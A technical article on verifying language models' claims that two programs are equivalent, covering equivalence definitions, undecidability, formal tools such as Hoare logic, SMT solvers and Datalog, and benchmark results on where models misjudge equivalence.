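# Checking Language Models' Claims of Program Equivalence with Formal Tools

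## What program equivalence means and what can check it

Two programs are equivalent if they behave the same, meaning that they produce the same result from the same input. Compilers rely on equivalence when they replace slow code with faster code, and programmers rely on it when they refactor, or reorganise code without meaning to change what it does. Language models now do a good deal of this rewriting. A model that refactors, optimises or translates a function makes an equivalence claim, whether or not it states one. A developer can also ask a model whether two programs are equivalent and get back only "equivalent" or "not equivalent". The model may be wrong in either case. A checker is a deterministic tool that tests the claim without relying on the model that made it. The value of its answer depends first on the definition of "the same" it uses.

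### Several definitions, several answers

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, treat a program p as a partial function. From a starting state s it either produces an output, written ⟦p⟧(s), or runs forever, in which case ⟦p⟧(s) has no value. Fix a set I of admissible inputs. Then p and q are equivalent on I when ⟦p⟧(s) = ⟦q⟧(s) for every s in I, which means that they terminate on the same inputs and produce equal outputs when they do. The choice of I can settle the matter by itself:

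```
A(n):  return n

B(n):  while n < 0: do nothing
       return n
```

A and B are equivalent on the non-negative integers but not on all integers, since A(-1) returns and B(-1) never does. The code doesn't show which set the programmer had in mind. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives the example of a year field that developers silently assume to be positive.

A weaker definition, partial equivalence, requires equal outputs only when both programs terminate. Under this definition, A and B are equivalent on all integers. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) describes it as the most commonly used definition. However, an endless loop is partially equivalent to every program, as Grossman (2011) points out in *Little Trusted Languages; Equivalence*, so the relation is not transitive. For example, `return 1`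 is partially equivalent to the endless loop, and the endless loop is partially equivalent to `return 2`, but `return 1` is not partially equivalent to `return 2`. A series of small rewrites, each producing a program partially equivalent to the previous one, can therefore end in a program that computes something different from the original.

Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, distinguish six notions of equivalence. Their full equivalence, which is the definition above, is partial equivalence plus mutual termination, meaning that one program terminates exactly when the other does. Full equivalence can be proved without establishing whether either program terminates. *A language-independent proof system for full program equivalence* does this for two programs that compute the Collatz sequence (halve an even number, triple an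 odd one and add one, repeat).

Papers use equivalence terms differently, which matters when comparing tools. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) defines partial equivalence to mean that the new version must match the old one wherever the old one terminates. This definition allows replacing B with A but not A with B. However, the paper's main theorem covers only inputs on which both versions terminate, which is the usual sense of partial equivalence.

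Refinement is one-directional by design. Languages such as C prescribe no result for some operations, such as division by zero, so a rewrite may behave in any way there. If the old program is `return x / y`, a new one that returns 0 when y is 0 and x / y otherwise refines it. The reverse change is not a refinement, because it removes the defined result for y = 0. Violations can be hard to spot. *Alive2 Part 2*, a post about a tool that checks the optimisations of the LLVM compiler framework, describes optimisations that merge `if (x) { if (y) S }` into `if (x & y) S`. When x is false, the merged version branches on y although the original doesn't, so if y holds "poison", LLVM's marker for the result of an erroneous operation, the merge turns a well-defined program into an undefined one.

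Refinement also works for programs that make arbitrary choices. Naumann (2020), in *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic*, defines equivalence over all pairs of terminating runs from the same starting state, and notes that under this definition only deterministic programs are equivalent to themselves. A program that returns a dice roll, for example, is not equivalent to its own copy. Refinement requires only that every result of the new program be one that the old program could have produced.

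Bug fixes need another relaxation of equivalence, because a fix has to change the buggy behaviour. Charalambous and colleagues illustrate this with a function `shrink` that should reduce both the width and the height of a box. The old version reduces only the width and the new one reduces both, so the two are not equivalent, but a caller that reads only the width cannot observe the change. Comparing only the width shows that the versions are equivalent for that caller, which is the answer the developer wanted.

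*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) also compares chosen parts of the state, but its criterion is stricter. It marks certain variables as watched and requires each watched variable in either program to have an equivalent watched variable in the other at exit. For example, `t = n + 1; r = t * 2` and `r = n * 2 + 2` are equivalent if only `r` is watched, but not if `t` is watched too, because nothing in the second program ends up equal to `n + 1`. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that this is stronger than observational equivalence, under which two programs are equivalent if swapping one for the other inside a larger program never changes its observable behavior. Their criterion can therefore reject a harmless rewrite because of a watched temporary variable that nothing reads afterward.

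At the permissive end, Ugare and Chandra call two patches equivalent modulo tests when they pass and fail the same tests in the repository's test suite. A and B meet this definition if the tests use only the inputs 0 and 5. `return 7` and `return 8` also meet it if the only test expects 9, because both fail.

None of these definitions covers speed. *ACL2PL PROGRAM EQUIVALENCE*, in the manual of the ACL2 theorem prover, includes errors and non-termination among the outcomes that must agree, but not the number of steps. If a model tries to optimise a function and makes it a thousand times slower, its claim of equivalence can still be true.

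### Why no algorithm decides it for all programs

The obstacle is the halting problem: no algorithm can tell, for every program P and input w, whether P eventually stops on w. Suppose someone had a procedure that decided full equivalence for all pairs. Given any P and w, they could write

```
F(n):  return 0

G(n):  run P on w
       return 0
```

F always returns 0. G returns 0 if P stops on w, and otherwise never returns. The two are equivalent exactly when P stops on w, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Partial equivalence is undecidable for the same reason. If the last line of G is `return 1` instead, F and G are partially equivalent exactly when P does not stop on w.

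Restrictions can make program equivalence decidable. Of the six notions of equivalence that Godlin and Strichman list, only k-equivalence is decidable, and only if variables range over finite domains. It considers executions where each loop runs at most k times and recursion goes at most k deep. A tool that decides k-equivalence performs a bounded check, so it cannot detect a difference that first appears on iteration k + 1.

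If two programs both terminate on some input with different outputs, a search that keeps adding inputs and running both programs a few more steps on each will eventually find that input. If no such input exists, the search runs forever, so it can never confirm that the programs are equivalent. If the programs differ only because one hangs where the other terminates, running them cannot establish the difference, since a program that has not stopped yet may still stop.

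A checker that always finishes and never errs needs a third answer besides "equivalent" and "not equivalent", which is "inconclusive". Wang and colleagues label a proof step "unresolved" when the solver times out on it. Charalambous and colleagues also report a proof as inconclusive when it succeeds vacuously, because no input can meet the precondition it assumes. In an experiment on uninitialised variables, Sistla and colleagues used a verifier with only two outputs, "YES" and "DON'T KNOW". When it returns "DON'T KNOW", the user cannot tell whether the explanation is bad or the tool failed to confirm a good one.

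### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker makes a false acceptance when it accepts a false equivalence claim, and a false rejection when it rejects a true one. A checker is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts every true claim in its scope.

For example, the expressions `x * x` and `x + x` agree at 0 and 2 and nowhere else, so the claim that they are equivalent is true on the set {0, 2} but false on all integers. A checker that runs both expressions at 0 and 2 and accepts if the results match would accept both claims. It is not sound, because it accepts the false one. A checker that accepts only programs with identical text would reject both claims, so it is sound but not complete. A third checker evaluates both expressions at every input when the set is finite, and compares their polynomial coefficients when the set is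 all the integers. It gets both claims right, and it is sound and complete for polynomials in one integer variable on such sets.

The clause about stated assumptions matters in practice because a checker can give the wrong answer when its assumptions don't match the machine. The third checker assumes integers of unlimited size. On a machine whose numbers wrap around at 256, `128 * x * x` and `128 * x` always agree, because x² − x is even, but the checker would reject this true claim because the coefficients differ. Accepting a false claim does more damage. A checker that assumes mathematical integers will accept replacing `x + 1 > x` with `true`, although the two disagree on wrapping bytes when x is 255. The proof is valid, but its premise is false for that machine.

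Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Useful tools usually give up some completeness to keep soundness, often through over-approximation. Charalambous and colleagues replace a function with a contract, a description that admits everything the function can do and possibly more. If equivalence is proved for everything the contract admits, it holds for the real function. If the proof fails, the failure may be spurious, because it may depend on a result that the contract allows but the function never produces. A loose contract therefore leads to more false rejections or inconclusive answers, but not to false acceptances.

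### The tools

Static analysis derives facts about a program without running it. One common product is the program dependence graph, which has a node for each statement and two kinds of edge. A data edge runs from a statement that sets a value to one that uses it, and a control edge runs from a test to the statements whose execution depends on it. In `if (c) d = foo(a);` the assignment to `d` has a control edge from the test of `c` and a data edge from the line that last set `a`. Horwitz, Prins and Reps, in *On the Adequacy of Program Dependence Graphs for Representing Programs*, proved that programs with isomorphic graphs, meaning the same statements connected in the same way, are strongly equivalent. Matching graphs is therefore a sound test of equivalence for the kind of programs they studied, but it is far from complete, since `x * 2` and `x + x` have different graphs. The graphs also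 support slicing, which cuts a program down to the statements that can affect a chosen value. Horwitz and Reps, in *The Use of Program Dependence Graphs in Software Engineering*, describe the graphs and slicing as a basis for tools that help programmers understand how versions of a program differ.

Datalog is a logic language made of facts and rules; its engine applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows. Sistla and colleagues introduce it with a five-line program that sets d to 2 on line 2 and passes d on line 3 to a function that should receive only zeros. The program facts are `defNonZero("d", 2)` and `outputFn("d", 3)`. Condensed into one line, the rules amount to

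```
isUnsafe() :- outputFn(x, l), defNonZero(x, k), k < l.
```

which reads: the program is unsafe if some x goes to the output function on line l after receiving a non-zero value on an earlier line k. The engine derives `isUnsafe`, correctly. Both ingredients can fail, though. Had someone written `defZero("d", 2)` by mistake, the engine would have found nothing wrong. And the rule ignores reassignment, so a variable set to 2, then to 0, then output would count as unsafe. The same machinery can check a model's explanation of why two programs are equivalent, once a formalizer, usually another model call, has turned the code and the explanation into facts.

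Hoare logic works with statements of the form {P} C {Q}, which mean that if condition P holds before the code C runs, and C terminates, then Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = y} x := x + 1 {x > y} means that if x equals y, then x is greater than y after x increases by 1. Proof rules combine such statements about small pieces of code into a statement about the whole program. Loops are the hard part because someone has to supply an invariant, a condition that each pass through the loop preserves. Relational Hoare logic is the two-program form, and its judgments mean that two code fragments started in related states end in related states. Wang and colleagues give the example of x := x + 1 and y := y + 2 with the relation y = 2x. The assignment rule reduces the judgment to the arithmetic fact that y = 2x implies y + 2 = 2(x + 1), so the relation still holds after both assignments. Equivalence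 is the special case in which equal inputs lead to equal outputs. The exact notion of equivalence depends on how the logic treats termination. Naumann's judgments constrain only pairs of runs that both terminate, while those of Wang and colleagues also require that the two fragments either both terminate or both run forever.

An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers, bits or arrays can be satisfied. To check whether two expressions are equivalent, one gives the solver a formula stating that their results differ. The formula `x * 2 ≠ x + x` has no solution, so those expressions are equivalent. For `x * x ≠ x + x`, the solver returns a solution such as x = 1, a counterexample that can be confirmed by running both expressions. Straight-line code is easy to translate into a formula, but a loop is harder because it can run any number of times. One can unroll each loop up to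 a limit, as the C verifier CBMC does, which gives a bounded check, or find loop invariants and have the solver confirm them. If the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

Proof assistants such as Coq and Lean check proofs that a person or a program has written, step by step, against a small set of logical rules. In Lean the running example is one line:

```
example (x : Nat) : x * 2 = x + x := by omega
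```

Here `omega`, a built-in procedure, finds the proof, and Lean's core then checks it. The difficulty is that Lean contains no description of Python or C++, so someone must first define formally what programs in the language do. That is manageable for a small language. For example, Rival, in *Semantic Equivalence*, uses Coq in a lecture to verify a micro-compiler. Ugare and Chandra consider it impractical for arbitrary repositories that span several languages and frameworks. The formal definition also becomes part of the trusted base, which includes the proof assistant's core and everything else that must be right for the checker's answer to be right.

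### Equivalence checking before language models

Most of these ideas are decades old. Naumann traces reasoning about pairs of programs to a 1983 paper by Nissim Francez, who observed that one can rename the variables of one program, run it after the other, and apply ordinary Hoare logic to the result as a single program. Such a combined program is called a product program. Nick Benton introduced the name "relational Hoare logic" in 2004.

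*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking each run of a compiler instead of proving the compiler itself correct. Such a proof is very hard and must be redone after every revision. In their method, an analyzer compares the source with the compiled code and generates either a counterexample or a proof script. A second program, simple enough for a person to verify almost by inspection, checks the script. The method doesn't depend on how the compiler produced its output, so the idea also applies to code written by a model.

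Regression verification applies equivalence checking to successive versions of the same program. For example, one version of a recursive function might compute `n + f(n-1)` and the next `f(n-1) + n`, both returning 0 at n = 0. Godlin and Strichman's rule for recursive procedures assumes that the inner calls return equal values for equal arguments, and replaces both with the same unknown u. Since n + u equals u + n, the versions are partially equivalent. Induction on the depth of nested calls justifies the assumption, because a terminating run has only finitely many of them. The induction does not cover runs that never terminate, so the rule establishes only partial equivalence. Godlin and Strichman argue in *Regression verification* that comparing versions can be easier than verifying one program against a specification, because nobody has to write the specification, the task splits naturally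 into parts, and an automatic invariant is enough for most loops and recursive functions in practice.

How well this works depends on how alike the programs are. Kiefer, Klebanov and Ulbrich, in *Relational Program Reasoning Using Compiler IR*, proved the equivalence of two implementations of `memchr`, the C library function that searches memory for a character, one with a `for` loop and the other with a `do-while` loop. At matching points inside the loops, the second counter is always one higher than the first and the pointers are equal. This simple relation is enough to prove equivalence. Programs written by different people have fewer such relations. Zhou, Heath and Harris (2017), in *Completely Automated Equivalence Proofs*, built a tool that searches for the product program and its invariants together, and applied it to 369 pairs of solutions from online coding sites. The earlier automated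 verifiers they tried could handle only one of the pairs they had collected.

Sistla and colleagues argue that language models are worth using even though these formal tools exist, because models are quick, work on source code without an elaborate build set-up, and are good at ignoring irrelevant details. The classical tools need more preparation. Kiefer and colleagues' checker first compiles C to LLVM's intermediate language, and Zhou and colleagues' tool takes Java bytecode, so both need code that compiles. A fragment under review often does not compile on its own.

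The two kinds of tool can also be used together. Charalambous and colleagues have a model propose a contract and a verifier test it against the code, so the proof never relies on a wrong contract. Sistla and colleagues have the model answer the question and explain its answer, and then they check the explanation. Their checker relies on facts that a model extracted, and they left comparing those facts with the code to future work.

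## How language models misjudge program equivalence

Measuring how often models misjudge equivalence requires program pairs already known to be equivalent or not, and no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary pairs. Benchmark builders therefore either change a program in a way they know preserves or breaks its behaviour, or collect programs that a formal tool or a test suite has already judged.

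### EquiBench: pairs from compilers and contests

*EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs in C, Python, x86-64 assembly and CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. The pairs fall into six categories, and in each category half the pairs are equivalent.

For the C category, a compiler analysis finds dead code, meaning statements that can never run, in random programs. Deleting dead code yields an equivalent pair, and deleting live code yields a non-equivalent one. The CUDA pairs come from a tensor compiler, which can turn one matrix calculation into many programs by splitting and reordering its loops. Equivalent pairs contain two programs for the same calculation, and non-equivalent pairs contain programs for different calculations. The assembly pairs come from Stoke, a superoptimizer, which searches for faster instruction sequences with the same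 effect. A pair counts as equivalent if Stoke formally verifies it, and as non-equivalent if the two programs give different results on a test case. The other three categories use Python submissions to programming contests, in pairs that differ in their algorithms, variable names or both. In the algorithm category, two accepted solutions to a problem count as equivalent, and an accepted and a rejected one count as non-equivalent.

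These labels are reliable but not certain. Wei and colleagues warn that the tools may have bugs and that a contest with too few tests may accept a faulty solution. The definition of equivalence also varies by category, and each prompt states it. In the dead-code category, the two programs must have the same internal state at every corresponding point. In one non-equivalent pair, the first program sets a variable `c` to 1 only if two pointers to different variables are equal, which never happens, and the second always sets it. Both return 0 and print nothing, so anyone who compared only their outputs would call them equivalent.

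The models had to answer with a bare yes or no, so guessing would score 50%. An earlier version of the paper covered 17 models, of which OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, did best:

| Category | Mean of 17 models | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code (C) | 47.9% | 68.8% |
| Loop restructuring (CUDA) | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Superoptimized code (x86-64) | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Different algorithms (Python) | 67.3% | 84.2% |
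| Renamed variables (Python) | 76.4% | 88.2% |
| Both (Python) | 67.0% | 83.2% |

The final version covers 19 models. The most accurate overall is o4-mini, from April 2025, at 82.3%. The best score by any model was 63.8% on CUDA and 76.2% on dead code, compared with 96.5% on renamed variables. Wei and colleagues also tried prompting four models with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, but overall accuracy never changed by more than 2.5 percentage points.

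A model can score near 50% while making almost all its errors on one kind of pair. On CUDA, GPT-4o correctly judged 99% of the non-equivalent pairs but none of the 200 equivalent ones. Even o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent CUDA pairs, against 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to restructured loops, which make two programs look unrelated and lead the models to conclude that they behave differently. The non-equivalent CUDA pairs perform different calculations, so they are a weak test of whether models also mistake non-equivalent programs for equivalent ones.

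In a small follow-up, Wei and colleagues took a CUDA pair that o3-mini had correctly called equivalent and deleted one synchronisation call from the second program, so that some threads could read shared data before others had finished writing it. The model still called the pair equivalent. It made the same mistake when they deleted a different synchronisation call instead. When told that synchronisation calls were missing, it rejected both pairs and explained the data races correctly, so it apparently had the relevant knowledge but had not applied it. This is only one pair, but reviewers of model-written code have to worry about subtle faults in nearly identical programs.

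### CETBench: small edits to working programs

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) tests such near-copies systematically. Its benchmark, CETBench, starts from pairs of Python contest submissions and applies one to five random edits to each pair. Each of the seven types of edit has a harmless and a harmful version. One type negates an `if` condition. Its harmless version also swaps the two branches, while its harmful version leaves them where they are. Another type renames a variable, either everywhere (harmless) or inconsistently (harmful). A third swaps two statements, which are independent of each other only in the harmless version. Oza and colleagues kept a harmless edit only if the program still passed all of the contest's tests, and a harmful one only if the program failed at least one.

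Some pairs start as two identical programs, others as two different correct solutions to the same problem. (The rest combine a correct solution with an incorrect one, or solutions to different problems.) The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three strongest models:

| Model | Identical, then harmful edits | Identical, then harmless edits | Two correct solutions, unedited | Two correct solutions, then harmful edits |
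|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81.0 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5-nano (August 2025) | 90.5 | 98.5 | 70.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 93.0 | 90.5 | 53.8 | 92.6 |

Smaller models did far worse in the first column. Mistral-7B detected 0.2% of the broken copies, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B detected 30.5%. The newer OpenAI models miss fewer faults than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1 wrongly rejects 9.5% of the harmless rewrites, three times GPT-4o's rate, and nearly half of the true claims about unedited correct solutions.

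Some of those rejections may be defensible. Oza and colleagues leave the problem description out of the prompt, so the model is not given the range of inputs the contest allows. If a problem restricts n to at least 1, two correct solutions may well differ at n = 0, and "non-equivalent" would then be the right answer over all integers. Wei and colleagues do include the description for their contest pairs.

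GPT-5.1's 92.6% in the last column should also be interpreted with care. The model had already labelled about half of these pairs non-equivalent before the harmful edits, so it could get those right by repeating its earlier answer, without detecting any fault. Oza and colleagues found many such cases in the models' written reasoning, where the model correctly answered "no" but attributed this to the harmless difference between the two algorithms and missed the edit that had broken the program.

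Asking for written reasoning improved the weaker models but lowered GPT-4o's score on broken copies from 81.0% to 65.5%. The 81.0% also depended partly on variable renaming, a conspicuous type of edit, since the score dropped to 75.5% on a test set that left renaming out. GPT-4o did slightly worse on translated code than on rewrites within one language. It recognised about 66% of unedited equivalent pairs when one program was in Java and the other in Python, compared with about 73% when both were in Python.

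These figures are a poor guide to how often current models err, since even GPT-5.1 is a year old as of December 2026. Wang and colleagues have put equivalence questions to later models. The tendency to judge by appearance is still worth remembering, because it leads models to reject true claims of equivalence when programs look different and accept false ones when programs look alike.

### Equivalent mutants

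Software testers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. In mutation testing, a tool makes many small changes to a program, each producing a "mutant", and the tester checks whether the test suite detects them. Some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, changing `return x` to `return x++` has no effect if `x` is a local variable, because the function returns the old value and the incremented one is never used. No test can expose such a mutant, so testers want to identify and discard it. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants in real projects are equivalent.

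They took 3,302 Java pairs and 1,088 C pairs from MutantBench, a collection of mutants with known labels, and used half for training and half for testing. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the equivalent and non-equivalent classes. With a plain yes-or-no prompt, a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 53.6% on Java and 19.4% on C. In the C test set, 453 pairs are equivalent and 91 are not, so always answering "not equivalent" would score about 14%. GPT-4 must have come close to doing that, so it rejected most of the true claims, as GPT-4o did on CUDA. Appearance can't explain the errors this time, because a mutant looks almost exactly like its original.

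Shu and colleagues also break the results down by the kind of change. One kind inserts a call that takes a number's absolute value. This is harmless if the number cannot be negative, as with a loop counter that starts at 0, but seeing this requires working out the variable's range. GPT-3.5, the best model on C with the plain prompt, judged 27 of 146 such mutants correctly. It got 48 of 103 right when the mutant replaced one comparison with another, such as `<` with `<=`. Shu and colleagues also found that, on C, the plain prompt produced 191 mistakes that none of the four other ways of using a model produced.

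Small models trained for the task did much better. CodeT5+, fine-tuned on the C training half, scored 91.6% and got all 146 absolute-value mutants right. UniXCoder, which has only 110 million parameters, scored highest on Java, at 86.6%. Both models were trained and tested on mutants of the same few programs, 19 in Java and 18 in C, so they may do worse on unfamiliar code. These classifiers also output only a label, so a developer who doubts it has no reasoning to examine.

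The comparison included one independent checker, Trivial Compiler Equivalence, which compiles the original and the mutant and compares the resulting machine code. Identical machine code means the programs are equivalent, provided the compiler is correct. Its F1 score on C was only 10.1%, but Shu and colleagues count every pair that fails to compile as a wrong answer, so the score reflects missing build context as well as the method's limits.

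### Making an agent write out its case

Asking for a one-word answer does little to make a model read carefully. Ugare and Chandra instead use an agent that can explore a whole repository, and require it to fill in a form before it answers. They call the method semi-formal reasoning because the form is structured like a proof but filled in with ordinary English.

The agent compares two patches for the same bug and decides whether they are equivalent modulo tests, meaning that they pass and fail the same tests. It can take up to 100 steps. It can search and read files, including the tests, but it cannot run the repository's code or look at the commit history. It can run small separate Python scripts to check how the language behaves. In the baseline, which Ugare and Chandra call standard reasoning, the same agent can explain its reasoning in any format.

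The form begins with the definition of equivalence. The agent must then state what each patch changes and what the relevant tests check, predict each test's result under each patch, and justify each prediction by tracing the code. Before giving its answer, it must name a test with different results if it concludes that the patches differ, or explain why no such test exists if it concludes that they are equivalent.

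Their main example is a bug in Django, a Python web framework, which printed two-digit years wrongly for years before 1000. The two patches compute the digits like this:

```
Patch 1:  format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
Patch 2:  '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

For the year 476, Python's built-in `format` would produce "0476", whose last two characters are "76". Patch 2 takes the remainder after division by 100, which is also 76. With standard reasoning, the agent stopped there and called the patches equivalent. With the form, it looked up `format` and found that the file being patched defines its own function of that name on line 340. Python checks the current module before the built-ins, so Patch 1 calls Django's function, which expects a date and interprets the "d" in "04d" as the day of the month. The integer 476 has no day, so Patch 1 crashes and its test fails, while Patch 2 passes.

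The arithmetic in the wrong answer was correct, but the answer relied on an unstated, false assumption about which function the name referred to. Requiring the agent to trace the call exposed the error.

### Where the accuracy gain falls

Ugare and Chandra first tried the method with Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches, written by different coding agents for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. In the non-equivalent pairs, the patches look alike but only one fixes the bug, and in the equivalent pairs, both patches pass all the tests.

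| | Standard reasoning | Semi-formal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Equivalent pairs | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Non-equivalent pairs | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Average steps | 10.08 | 28.17 |

The percentages correspond to 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs, so the form reduced false rejections from 22 to 7, but false acceptances only from 15 to 12. This is a large improvement for someone who wants to avoid discarding good patches, though the agent took about 2.8 times as many steps. The form helps little in keeping bad patches out, because the agent still accepted about one non-equivalent pair in six. Ugare and Chandra report that these errors typically occur because the agent fails to follow every relevant path through the code or overlooks an assertion in a test.

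The second experiment compared 200 randomly chosen patches, half of them correct, with the project's reference fix for each. A coding agent running on Gemini 3 Pro wrote the patches. Because the reference fix passes every relevant test, a patch is equivalent to it exactly when the patch passes them all too. Judging equivalence therefore became the same task as judging whether the patch works, as measured by the tests.

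| Method | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, patches and bug report only | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, with the full modified files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent, standard reasoning | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent, semi-formal reasoning | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Opus 4.5 did not improve with repository access until the form was added. A simple measure of text similarity, with its threshold tuned on the same 200 patches, reached 73%. Ugare and Chandra suggest using the agent's verdicts as a training signal for coding models, which would avoid the need to set up and run each project's tests.

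They examined the errors that Opus 4.5 still made and found three main causes:

- The agent assumed what a function does without tracing it fully, although the instructions told it to.
- The source code of a third-party library was unavailable, so the agent guessed a function's behaviour from its name.
- The agent noticed a real difference between the patches and wrongly decided that it would not affect the tests.

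The form helped less consistently on other tasks. On a benchmark of 15 questions about code, Opus 4.5 rose from 78.3% to 87.0%, but Sonnet 4.5 only from 84.2% to 84.8%. Asking for a longer argument also carries a risk, because, as Ugare and Chandra observe, deeper reasoning can make a wrong answer more confident. In one failure, the agent had to decide whether a program needed a check for an empty directory name. It traced five functions, found a way for the name to be empty and concluded that the check was necessary, but missed that another part of the program already handled the case.

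### A right verdict without a right argument

In formal verification, a certificate is useful because a simple program can check it, as with the proof scripts in translation validation. Ugare and Chandra call the agent's completed form a certificate and write that "the agent cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but no such program checks the form. The model that makes the claim also fills in the evidence, and it can enter an invented execution trace as easily as a real one. The first cause of error they list is incomplete tracing despite the instructions, which the form was supposed to prevent.

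The accuracy figures don't show how often an agent reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, because Ugare and Chandra scored only the final yes or no. They acknowledge that this may happen, and explain that judging the reasoning step by step would need expert reviewers. The 88.8% is therefore the proportion of correct verdicts. The proportion of correct certificates is unknown and could be a good deal lower, given how often Oza and colleagues found a correct "no" that rested on a harmless difference.

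Developers who judge an automatic bug repair only by its test results can accept a wrong patch. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in a Java library function that returned a stored value without checking whether it was null. One repair system wrongly claimed that returning the value was itself the mistake. Its patch passed every available test but was still incorrect. Equivalence modulo tests would have treated that patch as equivalent to a correct fix, but the system's explanation revealed the error.

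Nguyen Tung and colleagues look for incorrect explanations by asking the same model more questions. They alter the buggy program, ask the model to explain how to repair each variant, and then ask whether each new explanation applies to the original bug. Contradictory answers count against the original explanation. On 1,756 explanations that they labelled by hand, an average of 92% of those the method flagged were incorrect, but it flagged only 64% of the incorrect ones. As they note, the method can fail when a model's answers are consistent with its mistake, so an explanation that passes still has to be checked against the code.

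A model's argument matters even when its verdict is right. Suppose a model says that `abs(x) * abs(x)` and `x * x` are equivalent because `abs(x)` always equals `x`. The verdict is true for ordinary integers, but the reason is false for every negative number. A developer who believed the reason might delete `abs` elsewhere in the program, where removing it changes the result. A checker that examined the stated reason would reject this explanation, which would be a false rejection for someone who only wanted the verdict.

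Ugare and Chandra concede that their certificates, unlike formal proofs, cannot be checked automatically. They argue that formalising arbitrary repositories is impractical, that current models struggle with the exact syntax of proof assistants, and that a person can check a completed form more easily than the full record of an agent's steps. They see formal checking of a model's output as complementary to their method and propose combining the two in future work.

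This is a reasonable argument against demanding a complete proof, but much of what the agent writes down is simpler than that. In the Django case, the decisive evidence was that the file defines a function called `format` and that the call in Patch 1 refers to it. An ordinary program can confirm both without a formal definition of Python or Django. It can also run a test that the agent names as a counterexample, if the project's dependencies are installed. The reasoning from such facts to the verdict, which the form leaves in English, is harder to check.

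## Turning a model's explanation into facts that rules can check

Sistla and colleagues use fixed rules, instead of reasoning in English, to get from the facts to a verdict. They published the method in September 2025 and presented it in June 2026 at a workshop of PLDI, a conference on programming languages. Ugare and Chandra's talk on semi-formal reasoning opened the same session, and Satish Chandra co-wrote both papers.

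The method has three components. The analyzer, a language-model agent, finds the relevant code and answers the question. The formalizer, a separate model call, describes the two programs as a list of facts. The verifier, a Datalog engine called Soufflé, applies rules to the facts to check whether they meet the verification condition. In a small trial on 20 pairs of programs, the check caught six of the agent's eight wrong answers.

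### The two implications

An explanation justifies its conclusion only if two implications hold:

```
code semantics  ⇒  agent's claims  ⇒  verification condition
```

The left arrow means the claims are true of the code, and the right arrow means they are enough to establish the property in question. Suppose one program returns `max(a, b)` and the other returns `min(a, b)`. If the formalizer writes that both call `max`, its claims imply equivalence but aren't true of the code. If it writes only that both programs read `a` and `b`, its claims are true but don't imply equivalence.

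Soufflé tests only the right arrow. It receives the facts but not the code, so it would accept the mistaken facts about `max`. The formalizer's output is therefore part of the trusted base.

The verification condition depends on the question. Sistla and colleagues first tried the method on reports of uninitialised variables, where the condition is that some variable x has no initial value, its value flows to some y, and the program uses y. One path through the code is enough to satisfy this condition, but equivalence needs facts about every path, because the programs may differ on a path that the facts leave out.

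### Finding the code

The analyzer starts from partial code and a question, for example whether replacing one call with another would change the program's behaviour. If the question only describes a change, the analyzer writes the modified version itself. It has two tools, a code search and `cat`, which prints a file. It is instructed to check every assumption against the source code and to fetch the body of any function from Google's `absl` library that appears in only one of the two versions. It returns the original code, the modified code, any code common to both, and an explanation of whether the behaviour stays the same.

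Sistla and colleagues call this selection "implicit slicing". A conventional slicer follows the edges of the dependence graph backwards from a chosen statement and keeps whatever it reaches. Horwitz and Reps cite a theorem guaranteeing that, on any input for which the original program halts, the slice also halts and computes the same values at that statement. The analyzer's selection has no such guarantee. If the analyzer leaves out a function that matters, that function never reaches the formalizer or the rules.

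In the uninitialised-variable experiments, another model call turned the explanation into a step-by-step trace of the code, and the formalizer wrote facts from the trace. For equivalence, the formalizer instead works from the code that the analyzer collected. It produces facts about each program, facts that pair up the two programs, and a new explanation that refers to those facts. Soufflé uses only the facts, and the new explanation is meant to keep the model's output grounded.

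The check therefore doesn't verify each sentence of the analyzer's argument. If the analyzer gives a bad reason for a true claim and the formalizer then describes the code correctly, the claim can pass and the bad reason will go unnoticed.

### The vocabulary of facts

The formalizer may use only predicates from a fixed list. A predicate such as `def(x, f, l)` is a template, and a fact such as `def("a", "main.cpp", 1)` fills it in. These are the main ones, with f standing for a file and l for a line:

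| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def(x, f, l)` | Line l gives x a value |
| `use(x, f, l)` | Line l reads x |
| `flow(x, f1, l1, y, f2, l2)` | The value of x at line l1 reaches y at line l2 |
| `controldep(x, f1, l1, cond, choice, f2, l2)` | Whether x gets its value at line l1 depends on the test `cond` at line l2 having the outcome `choice` |
| `unaryFun(op, a, f, l)` | Line l applies `op` to one operand |
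| `binaryFun(op, a, b, f, l)` | Line l applies `op` to two operands |
| `watchVar(x, f, l)` | The check compares x at the exit |
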